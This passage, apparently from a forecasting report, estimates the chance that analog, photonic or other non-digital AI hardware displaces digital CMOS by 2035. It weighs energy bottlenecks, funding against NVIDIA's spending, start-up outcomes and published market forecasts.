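All of these networks learned their weights on digital computers. Training remains hard for analog hardware, as it was for Intel's ETANN. But Kalinin and colleagues cite an estimate that inference (running trained models) uses 90% of the energy in commercial AI, so a challenger could still reach 10% of new computing without training anything.

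### One operation dominates

Because AI computation is mostly matrix multiplication, a company can sell a device that does nothing else. IBM's Josephson team had to deliver a processor and its memory together before it could sell anything, but an analog or photonic accelerator can work as a card beside ordinary processors. Lightmatter and the Heidelberg team both let programmers keep using PyTorch, while earlier challengers had no comparable framework to build on.

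The rest of the system still limits the benefit. If multiplication takes a share f of the energy and a new device makes it k times as efficient, the whole system improves by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

Suppose multiplication takes 70% of the energy and a new device cuts that part tenfold. The total falls from 100 units to 30 + 7 = 37, a 2.7-fold improvement. Even if multiplication used no energy, the improvement would be 3.3-fold. The 70% is an illustrative figure that favors the new device.

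*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI accelerators used 58% of that energy, the processors and memory that support them 25%, idle machines kept in reserve 10%, and data-centre overheads such as cooling 8%. If a challenger cut the energy used by the accelerators and their own memory tenfold, the total would fall about 2.1-fold. Multiplication is only part of what an accelerator does, so a better multiplier alone would save less. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), which measured servers running language models, gives a similar share for GPUs, typically over 60%.

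The formula can understate the benefit because it assumes that nobody reorganises the work around the new device. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) modelled a cluster of NVIDIA A100 GPUs with twice the memory, memory speed or arithmetic speed. If the operator changed nothing else, no upgrade saved more than 6% of the energy. When the operator also changed the batch sizes and the division of work between chips, doubling the arithmetic speed saved 31% of the energy for generating text, which is still modest for a doubling. The energy fell because faster chips could serve more users at once without making them wait longer, so each load of the weights produced more text.

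### Most of the energy goes on moving data

Karfakis and colleagues also collected published measurements of how much energy each part of an A100 uses. One 16-bit matrix operation takes 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one byte from the chip's main memory takes about 105. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, so fetching it takes about 210 picojoules, roughly 150 times the 1.4 picojoules needed to multiply by it once and add the result (two operations).

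When a chip generates text for a single user, it uses each weight once per token. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that this token-by-token stage dominated the energy use of an A100, and that reading the prompt contributed very little. About 150 users would have to share each load of the weights for the arithmetic to use as much energy as the memory traffic. The A100 also wastes some arithmetic because it multiplies in fixed-size blocks and fills the gaps with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that this padding took up to 20.5% of the energy that varies with activity.

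A slow memory also wastes power in the rest of the chip. GPUs draw static power whether or not they are busy (*Where Do the Joules Go?*, 2026), so they keep drawing it while they wait for data. A photonic multiplier that fetched its weights from the same memory would save little energy. Lightmatter, a photonics company, acknowledges that data transfer would still limit efficiency even if the computing units used almost no energy.

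In-memory computing reduces the energy used to move data, which is larger than the energy used for arithmetic, so it is in principle the most promising of the challengers. Karfakis and Gupta cite system studies that project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an A100 for models whose weights fit into the arrays.

Large language models do not fit on these chips. ALBERT fitted on IBM's chip partly because the model's 12 layers share the same weights. The chip used 28.3 million memory cells to store those 7.1 million weights. A chip that holds only part of a model has to reload its arrays repeatedly, which can be slow. The Heidelberg processor takes 62 milliseconds to change its weights, long enough for it to process 62 million input vectors, although most of the delay comes from its control electronics.

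Attention is a separate difficulty because it multiplies two matrices that the network has just calculated from the text, so neither can be stored in memory beforehand. Flash and phase-change cells hold weights well for months, but writing to them is slow and gradually wears them out. Karfakis and Gupta therefore leave these multiplications to digital circuits.

Two groups have tried to run attention on analog or photonic hardware. The processor in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) loads both sets of changing values at once. It ran the main matrix operations, including attention, of a four-layer language model that sorts news articles by topic, and scored 0.905 on average compared with 0.930 for the electronic version. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* proposes computing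 attention with memory cells that store charge, keeping the core of the calculation in analog form to avoid conversions between analog and digital. The design replaces one of attention's standard functions with a simpler one, so existing models need adapting.

These results suggest that attention is an engineering problem rather than a physical barrier. But the hardware has to feed in new values continuously, which brings back the data traffic that in-memory computing was meant to remove.

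### Silicon is improving more slowly

Lightmatter argues that transistors and memory have effectively stopped improving per unit area of silicon, so doubling a chip's performance now means doubling its silicon, at exponentially rising cost. If that is right, today's challengers face a competitor that is improving more slowly than the one IBM's Josephson team faced.

The efficiency ratings partly support this. The H200, which uses the same processor design as the H100 of 2022, delivers about 2.8 TOPS per watt at 8 bits. In September 2025, Kalinin and colleagues put the latest GPUs at up to 4.5 TOPS per watt, a gain of about 60% in three years. At that rate efficiency doubles every four to five years, whereas the performance of CMOS mainframes in the 1990s doubled every 18 months. A challenger that began with a 2.7-fold advantage and never improved would stay ahead for about six years at the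 GPU rate, compared with just over two at the mainframe rate.

Digital chips have other ways to improve, however. Karfakis and colleagues modelled an A100-sized chip with memory stacked directly on the processor and a power limit of 250 watts instead of 400. For generating text, stacking alone made the chip 1.85 times as fast as a standard A100. Adding a logic process that was twice as fast and used half the energy raised the speedup only to 2.06. For training, the speedup was 1.17 with stacking alone and 1.47 with both changes. Most of the modelled gain in text generation therefore came from packaging. Heat may make such stacks hard to build, and these figures are projections, like the challengers' figures.

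Designers of digital chips such as IBM's NorthPole have also copied the main advantage of in-memory computing, whereas nobody in the 1980s could give bipolar silicon the low power of a Josephson junction.

### Which old obstacles remain

Variation between components is now a smaller problem. It ruined tunnel-diode logic and made ETANN hard to use, but neural networks now run on analog and photonic hardware with accuracy within a few percentage points of what they achieve on digital hardware, at least at modest size. Challengers also no longer have to replace a whole computer or persuade programmers to rewrite their software.

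A good device still does not guarantee a good system, a problem that hurt IBM's Josephson logic. An analog multiplier can be many times as efficient as a digital one, but converters, memory and supporting processors can reduce the gain to twofold or threefold. IBM could not build a satisfactory Josephson cache, and memory is now the tightest limit on analog arrays, because AI models need far more of it than any computer of the 1980s did.

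Transistors now improve more slowly, which weakens competition from silicon. But digital AI chips have also adopted low-precision arithmetic, whereas earlier challengers could expect digital machines to keep using exact arithmetic of 32 bits or more. Neural networks' tolerance for error therefore gives analog hardware less of an advantage than it would have had against the processors of ten years ago.

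Neural networks help some of the four families more than others. Analog in-memory computing gains most, because neural networks tolerate its imprecision and it moves weights less. Photonic computing also benefits from this tolerance but still has to fetch its data. Most neuromorphic chips are already digital, so the tolerance helps them less. Superconducting logic gains almost nothing, because it computes with exact bits and its old problem of low memory density matters more for AI than for the computers IBM had in mind. A forecaster who thinks neural networks have changed the odds should therefore raise them mainly for analog in-memory chips running models small enough to fit on them.

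## Does the money spent on AI improve the odds?

Supporters of new AI hardware also argue that it has far more money behind it than earlier challengers had. One start-up has raised more in a single round than IBM spent on Josephson logic in almost 20 years. The money probably improves the odds, because it pays for more attempts and keeps each one going longer. But the improvement is probably smaller than you might expect from the sums involved, because the same boom also pays for much more research on digital chips.

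### What the earlier programmes cost

Mody puts the total cost of IBM's Josephson programme at roughly a quarter of a billion 2016 dollars. Cray Computer had spent more than $200 million by 1995, including $100 million from Cray Research, according to the Los Angeles Times. US consumer prices have risen by roughly 40% since 2016 and more than doubled since 1995, so in 2026 dollars IBM spent about $350 million and Cray Computer more than $430 million.

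Unconventional AI, the oscillator company, raised $475 million within two months of its founding, Globes reports. Its chief executive, Naveen Rao, called this the first phase of a plan that could reach $1 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Unconventional AI Raises $475 Million Seed Round at $4.5 Billion Valuation*. Neurophos, which is developing a photonic processor, has raised $118 million in total, including $110 million in January 2026. Lightelligence raised $323 million when it listed in Hong Kong in April 2026, according to China Daily's *Optical computing firm Lightelligence jumps 400% in HK debut* (2026).

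The table compares these sums with the research budget of NVIDIA, the leading digital chip designer. NVIDIA spent $7.05 billion on research and development in the quarter to 26 July 2026, or about $78 million a day (NVIDIA, 2026).

| Programme | Reported amount | In 2026 dollars | Days of NVIDIA's research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Josephson programme, 1964–1983 | About $250 million (2016 dollars) | About $350 million | 4.5 |
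| Cray Computer, to 1995 | More than $200 million | More than $430 million | 5.5 |
| Unconventional AI, first round | $475 million | $475 million | 6 |
| Lightelligence, Hong Kong listing | $323 million | $323 million | 4 |
| Neurophos, all rounds | $118 million | $118 million | 1.5 |

In 2016 Mody doubted that anyone could still build a programme like IBM's. Private investors have since shown they will fund one, at least during a boom. Unconventional AI's first round would cover IBM's peak annual budget, about $70 million in 2026 dollars, for nearly seven years. The same sum may also buy more today, because a company that designs analog chips can order them from TSMC, while IBM had to build its own pilot line.

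### What extra time is worth

More money would have helped Cray Computer more than it would have helped IBM. Cray Computer closed for lack of money, although the Los Angeles Times reports that even many of Seymour Cray's biggest supporters doubted that the company could ever support itself. Its liquidation accounts show net assets of $2.9 million at the start of July 1995 and a shortfall of $2.5 million three months later, mainly because it wrote down its property and equipment by $11.2 million.

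IBM, by contrast, could have afforded to continue, but it stopped because two more years of work made the forecast for Josephson logic worse. The money paid for finding the technology's limits. Keyes wrote in 1985, in a passage that Mody quotes, that such limits "must be discovered by expensive experience".

Unconventional AI plans to test several prototypes over several years without seeking early revenue, so it avoids Cray's problem of needing a sale before the machine was ready. But it also lacks the paying customers who gave makers of the transistor and flash memory income and manufacturing experience. Meanwhile, digital chips keep improving. If their efficiency doubles every four to five years, a challenger that takes five extra years needs about twice the performance to keep the same lead.

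### More attempts and the obstacles they share

If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, which is within the range that the historical record gives for a single programme, four independent attempts have a 19% chance of producing at least one success. Eight have a 34% chance, nearly twice as high.

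Now suppose that all the attempts face the same obstacle, such as slow memory, and that q is the probability that anyone can overcome it. If nobody can, every attempt fails. If each attempt still has an overall chance of p, the chance of at least one success becomes

q × [1 − (1 − p/q)ⁿ]

This can never exceed q, however many companies try.

| Attempts | Independent | Shared obstacle, q = 20% | Shared obstacle, q = 10% |
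|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 14% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 34% | 18% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 56% | 20% | 10.0% |

With q at 10%, doubling from four attempts to eight adds barely half a percentage point.

Today's challengers are only partly independent of one another. An oscillator chip, a photonic processor and a superconducting circuit could each fail for its own physical reasons, so spreading money across them somewhat reduces the risk that all of them fail. Funding another company with a similar design therefore improves the odds much less than funding one with a different design. But analog and photonic chips both need data converters, and both have to load large models from ordinary memory. All the challengers also compete with digital chips and depend on continued spending on AI. If that spending fell, they would lose investors and customers together.

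The headline totals also overstate the number of attempts, because much of the money for photonics goes to companies that use light to move data rather than to compute. *Стартап Volantis привлёк $88 млн на фотонную память в обход фосфида индия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, lists rounds of $500 million for Ayar Labs, $400 million for Lightmatter and $88 million for Volantis. All three now work mainly on optical links, and together they raised more than eight times as much as Neurophos.

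### The boom also pays for digital chips

NVIDIA reported revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier, and $115.8 billion in the following quarter. Its research spending in the July quarter was 64%, or $2.8 billion, higher than a year earlier. That increase was almost six times Unconventional AI's first funding round.

Unconventional AI, Lightelligence, Neurophos, Mythic and the superconducting start-up Snowcap have raised about $1.1 billion in total. NVIDIA spends that much on research in two weeks. The real gap is larger, because Lightelligence makes most of its sales in interconnect and because TSMC and the memory makers also pay for research that improves digital chips. But a large budget doesn't guarantee fast progress, as the recent slow gains in GPU efficiency show. A challenger can also work on one narrow problem, while NVIDIA pays for software,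 networking and many products.

NVIDIA also uses its income to secure supplies. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mostly because of long-term contracts for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A challenger that needs high-bandwidth memory has to buy it in the same market.

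Photonic companies also have a supply problem with indium phosphide, a material used for lasers. According to iXBT, China controls about 70% of the supply, and wafer prices had risen by about 250% by June 2026. Volantis chose gallium arsenide lasers to avoid depending on indium phosphide.

### Five digital start-ups with money and demand

An earlier group of start-ups makes it possible to look at the effect of money without the risk of new physics. Graphcore, Wave Computing, Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova all designed digital CMOS chips for AI, and all raised hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Their results differ widely:

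- Wave Computing raised more than $200 million and filed for bankruptcy in April 2020. It came out of bankruptcy as MIPS, the processor designer it had bought two years earlier, and gave up its AI chip.
- Graphcore, a British company, raised about $700 million, and investors valued it at about $2.8 billion in 2020. Its revenue in 2022 was only $2.7 million. SoftBank bought it in 2024 for a price that press reports put at around $600 million.
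- SambaNova reached a valuation of about $5 billion in 2021. In 2025 it cut staff and turned from training to inference. Press reports late that year had Intel negotiating to buy it for about $1.6 billion, but no sale followed, and SambaNova raised new money in early 2026.
- Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, signed a contract with OpenAI in January 2026 that press reports valued at more than $10 billion.
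- Groq agreed in December 2025 to license its technology to NVIDIA, and its chief executive moved there. Press reports put the price at $20 billion.

Neurophos (2026), which has a Groq co-founder as an adviser, calls Groq's deal with NVIDIA an acquisition, but Groq announced it as a non-exclusive licence. NVIDIA's accounts show that it paid Groq $2.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026. By then Groq 3 LPX, a chip that generates text quickly, was in full production under NVIDIA's name.

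Cerebras and Groq became valuable by selling fast text generation. Both keep a model's weights in memory on the chip, which avoids the delay of fetching them from separate memory. Graphcore had also put an unusually large memory on its chip, but before many customers wanted fast text generation. Funding kept Cerebras and Groq in business until that demand appeared, which is the best evidence here that longer funding can change an outcome.

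None of the five has come close to supplying 10% of new AI computing. If all five count as failures, Laplace's rule gives the next such company a 1 in 7 chance (14%) of reaching that share. A company with a new kind of device also needs the device to work. If the device has a 50% chance of working at scale, the combined chance falls to 7%.

There are two reasons not to rely on this figure. Cerebras and SambaNova are still in business, so their outcomes aren't known yet. And a working analog or photonic chip might offer a larger gain than the digital start-ups could, which would make customers more willing to switch. The estimate is more useful as a warning that capital and demand haven't been enough to take a large share from NVIDIA, even for chips that didn't depend on new physics.

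The Groq deal also suggests how a challenger could reach 10% without beating NVIDIA. A hardware shift is defined by how chips compute, not by who sells them, so an analog design that NVIDIA bought and then sold in volume would count. Full production began about eight months after the agreement with Groq. An analog design would probably take longer, because Groq's earlier digital chips were already running in data centres.

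### Would a power shortage make buyers switch?

Investors argue that data centres are running short of electricity and will pay for anything that uses less. Michael Stewart of Microsoft's venture fund M12, which invested in Neurophos, told Verdict that AI will need disruptive approaches to computing before the end of the decade. The argument has some historical support, since heat helped push IBM's mainframes from bipolar chips to CMOS.

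The value of energy efficiency depends on what limits the data centre. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000 and draws 700 watts all year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $490 a year. A chip that did the same work with half the power would save about $245 a year, or roughly $1,200 over five years. That is 4% of the purchase price, and few buyers would risk using unfamiliar hardware to save that much.

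The result changes if the site can't get more power and has customers for everything it can compute. Halving the energy per token then lets the operator sell twice as many tokens. Operators should pay a great deal for hardware that does this, so the investors' argument is sound as long as power is the tightest limit.

However, semiconductor capacity and memory are also in short supply. Moshe Tanach, whose company NeuReality is joining Unconventional AI, named energy and semiconductor capacity as limits, and NVIDIA's huge memory contracts suggest that it expects memory to stay scarce. A shortage of power also increases demand for efficient digital chips, which buyers can order now. The challengers have yet to prove that they save power in complete systems.

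Buyers would also need the hardware in very large quantities. A tenth of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 would be almost $11 billion. Lightelligence sold about $2.8 million of optical computing products in the first half of the year. A power shortage gives buyers a reason to consider the challengers, but it can lead to a hardware shift only if one of them can manufacture at thousands of times Lightelligence's scale.

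### What a high valuation measures

A valuation of $4.5 billion for a company without a product looks like a strong vote of confidence. It is also what an investor might pay for a small chance at a very large prize. If investors want a return of r a year for t years, and the company would be worth W if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, a valuation of V implies a probability of success of

V × (1 + r)ᵗ / W

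NVIDIA's net income of $59.7 billion a quarter comes to about $239 billion a year. If success means earning a tenth of that, a successful rival would earn about $24 billion a year and, at 20 times earnings, be worth about $480 billion. With a required return of 20% a year for ten years, Unconventional AI's valuation implies about a 6% probability of success. The implied probability is about 2% with a required return of 10%, and about 13% with 30%.

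These rough numbers overlap with the chances estimated from the historical record. Andreessen Horowitz, which helped to lead the round, called the work a major technical moonshot, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. That description fits a long shot better than a likely winner. Investors can also make money without a hardware shift, for example if the company sells digital chips or a larger company buys it for its engineers.

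Valuations also move quickly when little about the hardware has changed. Olix, a British company whose chips will exchange data by light, raised $312 million at a valuation of $3.3 billion, more than three times the figure six months earlier. Eastern Eye's *British AI chip startup lands £231m funding* (2026) reports that Olix's first chip is due in the second half of 2027. Investors valued NeuReality at $220 million in 2023, but Globes reports estimates that Unconventional AI is paying $150 million to $200 million for it. Rao was one of NeuReality's early investors, so the buyer already knew the company well.

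Lightelligence's listing is the clearest example of investor demand. Its shares rose as much as 408% on the first day. KrASIA's *Lightelligence debuts in Hong Kong as optoelectronic computing gains traction* puts its closing market value at more than $10.2 billion, about 660 times its 2025 revenue. The company lost 1.3 billion yuan ($191 million) that year. Large investors had agreed in advance to buy more than 71% of the offering, which left few shares for others. A week earlier, shares in a maker of test equipment for optical communications had risen 876% on their first day, so investors wanted shares across the sector, not just in optical computing.

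Lightelligence's market share can easily mislead. KrASIA reports that the company had 88.3% of China's "independent" optical interconnect market in 2025, but that category apparently leaves out Huawei. Lightelligence's share of the whole market was only 1.4%.

Even in the forecast that accompanied the listing, optical computing chips don't reach 20% of AI inference in mainland China until 2040. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan made the forecast, which starts from a share of under 0.5%, according to China Daily. At a constant annual growth rate, the share would be about 5% in 2035.

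## How likely is a shift away from digital CMOS by 2035?

The probability of a hardware shift is about 3% to 10% by the end of 2035 and below 1% by the end of 2030. These ranges come from two calculations, one that adjusts the historical record for the evidence about AI and one that multiplies the chances of the steps a challenger still has to complete. Both depend on judgements, and readers who disagree with a number can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

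### Adjusting the historical record

Freitas-Groff recommends adjusting a base rate by asking what odds ratio each argument implies. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Evidence changes them by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the shift is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the shift is not coming. A forecaster who starts at 4% has odds of 4 to 96, or 0.042. If the AI-specific evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds rise to 0.125 and the probability to 0.125/1.125, or 11%. If the ratio is 10, the probability rises to 29%.

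| Starting probability | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| 4% | 2% | 8% | 11% | 29% |
| 7% | 4% | 13% | 18% | 43% |
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 25% | 53% |

A sceptic would start at 4%, close to the estimate that Jeffreys' prior gave for a single programme. The record as a whole supported an estimate of 5% to 10% for displacement by 2035. A hardware shift is easier to achieve than displacement, which is a reason to start nearer 10%, although no past programme achieved a shift either.

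Encouraging facts are often weaker evidence than they seem. Unconventional AI's $475 million funding round, for example, is only modest evidence for a shift, because investors in a boom also fund long shots that fail. If such funding would appear in 80% of the worlds where a shift comes and in 50% of those where it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.6. The table applies the same reasoning to the main pieces of evidence. All the percentages are judgements.

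| Evidence in late 2026 | Chance of seeing it if a shift comes by 2035 | Chance if it doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's main arithmetic suits the challengers | 90% | 45% | 2.0 |
| Investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into them | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Digital chips improve more slowly than in the 1990s | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
| Photonic companies turn to interconnect | 60% | 85% | 0.7 |
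| No challenger has large data-centre sales or a measured energy saving in a complete system | 30% | 90% | 0.3 |

The last row has the most effect. Past winners took about five years or more to go from first sale to dominance. A challenger that goes on sale in 2028 could still succeed by 2035, but if a shift were coming by then, there would probably be clearer signs by now.

The five ratios multiply to about 1, so the evidence for and against a shift roughly cancels. But multiplying them assumes that each row is separate evidence, and the first three overlap. Investors fund these companies partly because the workload suits their hardware and digital chips are improving more slowly. Counting the first three rows as one fact with a ratio of 2 lowers the product to about 0.5. A forecaster who finds the lack of sales half as telling, with a ratio of 0.67, gets a product of about 2.

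The evidence therefore supports a ratio between 0.5 and 2. Someone could justify a ratio of 3 only by giving little weight to the missing products, and a ratio of 10 would require evidence that doesn't yet exist. A ratio of 1 leaves the starting forecast of 5% to 10% unchanged, and ratios from 0.5 to 2 put it between about 3% and 18%.

The lack of products is much stronger evidence against a shift by 2030 than against one by 2035. Only four of the nine years will have passed by the end of 2030, so the starting range shrinks to about 2% to 4%. If a shift were coming that soon, the chance of seeing no large sales in late 2026 would be perhaps 5%, compared with 90% otherwise. Replacing the last row with the ratio of those two chances gives a probability of 0.4% to 0.8%.

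Development times support a figure that low. The industry chapter (*行業概覽*) of Lightelligence's draft listing document on HKEXnews gives the usual schedule for an optical computing product. Designing the chip and sending it for manufacture takes about 18 months, samples take another six, and volume production follows six to twelve months later. A project that started in January 2027 would reach volume production in the second half of 2029 and have about a year to win a tenth of the market.

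### Multiplying the remaining steps

On the inside view, a shift requires at least one challenger to have a working chip, a complete system that is clearly better than a digital one, software, volume production and customers who buy at scale. The first column below gives the chance of each step in isolation, and the second gives its chance if all the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Judged in isolation | Given the earlier steps |
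|---|---|---|
| A chip does the matrix arithmetic of a large current model accurately enough | 80% | 80% |
| A complete system needs a third of the energy or money of a digital one | 20% | 20% |
| Customers' software runs on it | 60% | 80% |
| A manufacturer produces it in volume | 50% | 70% |
| Buyers install enough for 10% of a year's new AI computing by 2035 | 40% | 60% |
| All five | 1.9% | 5.4% |

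The second column is the correct one to multiply. A company that had shown a threefold saving in a complete system would attract programmers, fab capacity and customers, so the later steps become more likely once the second step has succeeded. Ignoring this link gives a forecast almost three times too low.

The number of steps in a forecast can also distort the result. If a forecaster gives each of five steps a 70% chance, the product is 17%. Splitting each step in two and giving every half 70% lowers it to 2.8%, even though nothing about the technology has changed. Advocates can make the opposite error by giving each of five steps 90%. The product is 59%, which may look moderate because no single number is extreme.

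The chain also covers only one route to a shift. If other routes, such as NVIDIA buying an analog design, add 1.5 percentage points, the total is about 7%. But Etiemble's rule that a newcomer needs a tenfold advantage would make the second step much less likely. If that step's probability were 5% instead of 20%, the chain would give only 1.3%.

A reasonable range from this method is 2% to 7%, slightly lower than the range from the historical record. Weighting the two methods about equally gives an overall range of 3% to 10% for 2035.

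### Which of the four families could do it?

Three of the four features that marked past winners can help rank the families. The fourth, an incumbent near a physical limit, is the same for all of them. The scores are judgements.

| Family | Paying market outside data centres | Can use existing fabs | Becoming cheaper per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog in-memory | Partly: samples and early access for small devices | Yes | Unknown |
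| Photonic | Partly: mostly interconnect | Partly: also needs lasers | Not shown |
| Superconducting | Partly: measurement and quantum computing | Partly: needs new materials | Not shown |
| Neuromorphic, analog designs only | Yes: cameras and touchpads | Yes | Not shown for processors |

No family of alternative hardware has shown falling cost per function, the feature that best separated past winners from losers. The neuromorphic family does well on the other two features, but its customers are buying sensors, and its large processors are digital, so they don't count as a shift away from digital CMOS.

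A shift to analog chips made in CMOS fabs is more likely than a shift to superconducting logic. These chips include in-memory designs and the oscillator and thermodynamic chips that Unconventional AI and Normal Computing are developing. Their developers can order test chips from an established manufacturer, correct them and order again. They can also sell to makers of earphones or cameras before they approach data centres. Only one past challenger, Intel's ETANN, gave up digital arithmetic while keeping CMOS production, so the record against these chips is also short.

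Six of the twelve failed programmes used superconducting circuits. CMOS chips had at least 10,000 times as many transistors as the chips of IARPA's C3 programme had junctions. Closing that gap would take more than 13 doublings, so even one doubling a year would not close it in nine years. With a clock 30 times as fast, superconducting chips would need between eight and nine doublings. That is still nearly one a year, which is very demanding for an industry without a product, so the chance of a shift to superconducting logic by 2035 is probably a small fraction of 1%.

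Using CMOS fabs also has the drawback of making it easy for companies to give up analog arithmetic. Intel's next neural chip after ETANN was digital, and Mythic has already bought a digital processor designer. Some of today's analog companies may succeed by selling mostly digital chips, which would not be a shift away from digital CMOS.

Photonic computing falls in between. It can use much of silicon manufacturing, but a World Economic Forum report (2025) lists misalignment and the difficulty of storing optical data among its remaining obstacles. Quanta Magazine's *AI Needs Enormous Computing Power. Could Light-Based Chips Help?* describes a system called HITOP that uses time, space and wavelength together to spread the energy used to convert between electronic and optical signals over more calculations. Its developers reported that it could run models 25,000 times as large as earlier chip-based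 optical networks, but those were tiny.

Training on the hardware itself could help both analog and photonic chips, because the network learns to compensate for the errors of the device it runs on. According to lecture slides by the MIT researcher Englund (2025), a network trained this way reached 92.7% accuracy, the same as a digital model with the same number of weights. The accuracy is encouraging, but it is not evidence that training would use less energy at the scale of a modern language model.

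Analog chips made in CMOS fabs account for roughly two-thirds of the forecast probability of a shift by 2035, and photonic processors account for most of the rest. This split is less certain than the total because it depends on comparing companies that publish very different kinds of figures.

### What other forecasters expect

Published forecasts of photonic computing range from a tiny niche to a third of the market. Frost & Sullivan forecasts that its share of China's AI inference chips will rise from under 0.5% to 20% by 2040, according to *業務*, the business chapter of Lightelligence's listing document on HKEXnews.

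The consultancy's revenue forecasts in the industry chapter are much more modest for the years before 2036. They show China's sales of optical computing products rising from RMB 63.7 million (about $9 million) in 2025 to RMB 1.46 billion in 2030 and RMB 27.9 billion in 2035. In the same chapter, China's whole market for AI computing products is forecast to reach RMB 1,955 billion in 2031. If that market stopped growing after 2031, optical computing would have 1.4% of it in 2035.

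The worldwide share is even smaller. Frost & Sullivan expects global optical computing sales of RMB 29.1 billion in 2035, which is 0.3% of the sales it forecasts for all AI computing products in 2031. To provide a tenth of new computing with that revenue, photonic hardware would have to do more than 30 times as much computing per yuan as the average product. The forecast therefore implies no shift to photonic hardware by 2035, even though Lightelligence, a photonic company, paid RMB 450,000 (about $66,000) for the research behind these figures.

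The document's market estimates are not very reliable. A table comparing electrical and optical links gives a global market of RMB 17.65 billion in 2030 for optical links within a server or tightly connected group. A chart in the same chapter gives RMB 180.5 billion for China alone that year, perhaps because it uses a broader definition.

Lightelligence's founder, Shen Yichen, expects photonic chips to make up more than 30% of the processors in computing centres within five years, up from less than 3% today, according to PIC Magazine's *Lightelligence backs silicon photonics*. Both numbers are so far above Frost & Sullivan's that he may be including chips that only carry data with light. The newsletter State of the Future's *Optical Computing* predicts that chips combining electronics and light will account for 30% of high-performance computing by 2030, which would also require extraordinary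 growth.

Market researchers disagree even about current sales. Roots Analysis' *Optical AI Accelerator Market* estimates them at $2.22 billion and forecasts $146 billion by 2040. Its growth rate implies a starting year of 2026, when Frost & Sullivan expects sales of only about $17 million in China, by far the largest market in its forecast. Roots Analysis must be counting many more products. Even so, its forecast implies sales of about $33 billion in 2035, or 2.5% of the worldwide AI computing market that Frost & Sullivan expects for 2031.

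The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Could Optical Computing Solve AI's Power Demands?* gives a forecast of $3 billion for optical processors in 2034, less than three days of NVIDIA's data-centre sales at the late-2026 rate. The market research firm Yole Group calls optical computing very early-stage. However, *Optical Computing*, from GESDA, a Swiss foundation that tracks emerging science, cites two advanced processors from start-ups and suggests that the technology may be close to a commercial breakthrough.

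The Metaculus question *Will photonic tensor cores be ubiquitous in machine learning by 2030?* concerns units that multiply matrices with light. In December 2024 its 96 forecasters put the chance at 13%. By November 2025 it had fallen to 7%, according to the list of similar questions beside isinlor's *Quantum-enhanced machine learning by 2040?* (2022). If the probability were spread evenly over the time left, a year without success would have lowered it only to about 10% or 11%, so the forecasters had become more sceptical.

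Even 7% looks too high, because "ubiquitous" suggests a share well above a tenth and the deadline leaves time for only about one product generation. Freitas-Groff notes that most people struggle to judge probabilities close to zero, which may explain part of the gap. Some forecasters may also have read "ubiquitous" loosely, such as to mean common in research.

### How accurate are long-range technology forecasts?

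Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that technology forecasts are often right about what will happen but wrong about when. The essay's main example is Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers foresaw much of ordinary life in the 2000s, including pocket computers. Few of them profited from their predictions, because they started years too early or too late. Gwern also cites virtual reality, which people imagined in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough.

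The essay collects cases, mostly ideas that eventually worked, without systematically scoring forecasts. Forecasts for rivals to silicon did worse. Neither the practical alternative to MOS that Bob Ryan forecast for 2000 nor the new switch that the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative forecast for 2020 has appeared. Performance forecasts also call for caution. According to AIP Publishing, the designers of one photonic tensor core expected it to outperform an electronic chip by two to three orders of magnitude. Lightmatter's later processor, a different design, used more energy per operation than a 2022 GPU is rated to use.

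If Gwern is right about timing, even a strong belief in analog computing implies only a modest probability of a shift by 2035. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that non-digital chips will eventually do a tenth of AI computing and that, if they do, they are equally likely to reach that share in any of the next 40 years. The chance that they reach it in the next nine years is 0.4 × 9/40, or 9%. A forecast well above 10% requires much more confidence in eventual success or a specific reason to expect it soon.

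Forecasters have also misjudged digital progress. In the early 1970s, engineers doubted that optical lithography could print as finely as it later did, and such underestimates make challengers look better than they are. Current forecasts could instead underrate challengers if digital chips stall sooner than expected, which is one reason to keep the top of the range at 10%.

### What should change the forecast

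Some observations would justify a large update. The figures use rough likelihood ratios to show how each observation alone would change a 5% forecast for 2035. The observations overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't simply multiply their ratios.

- **An independent benchmark win (ratio 4, giving 17%).** A complete analog or photonic server would have to beat a current digital one on energy while running a current large model at comparable accuracy. MLPerf, a set of competitions run by the industry body MLCommons, would be a natural place to show this. Speed alone would mean less. In the June 2022 round Google's digital chips won five tests and NVIDIA's won three, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and NVIDIA's sales have multiplied since.
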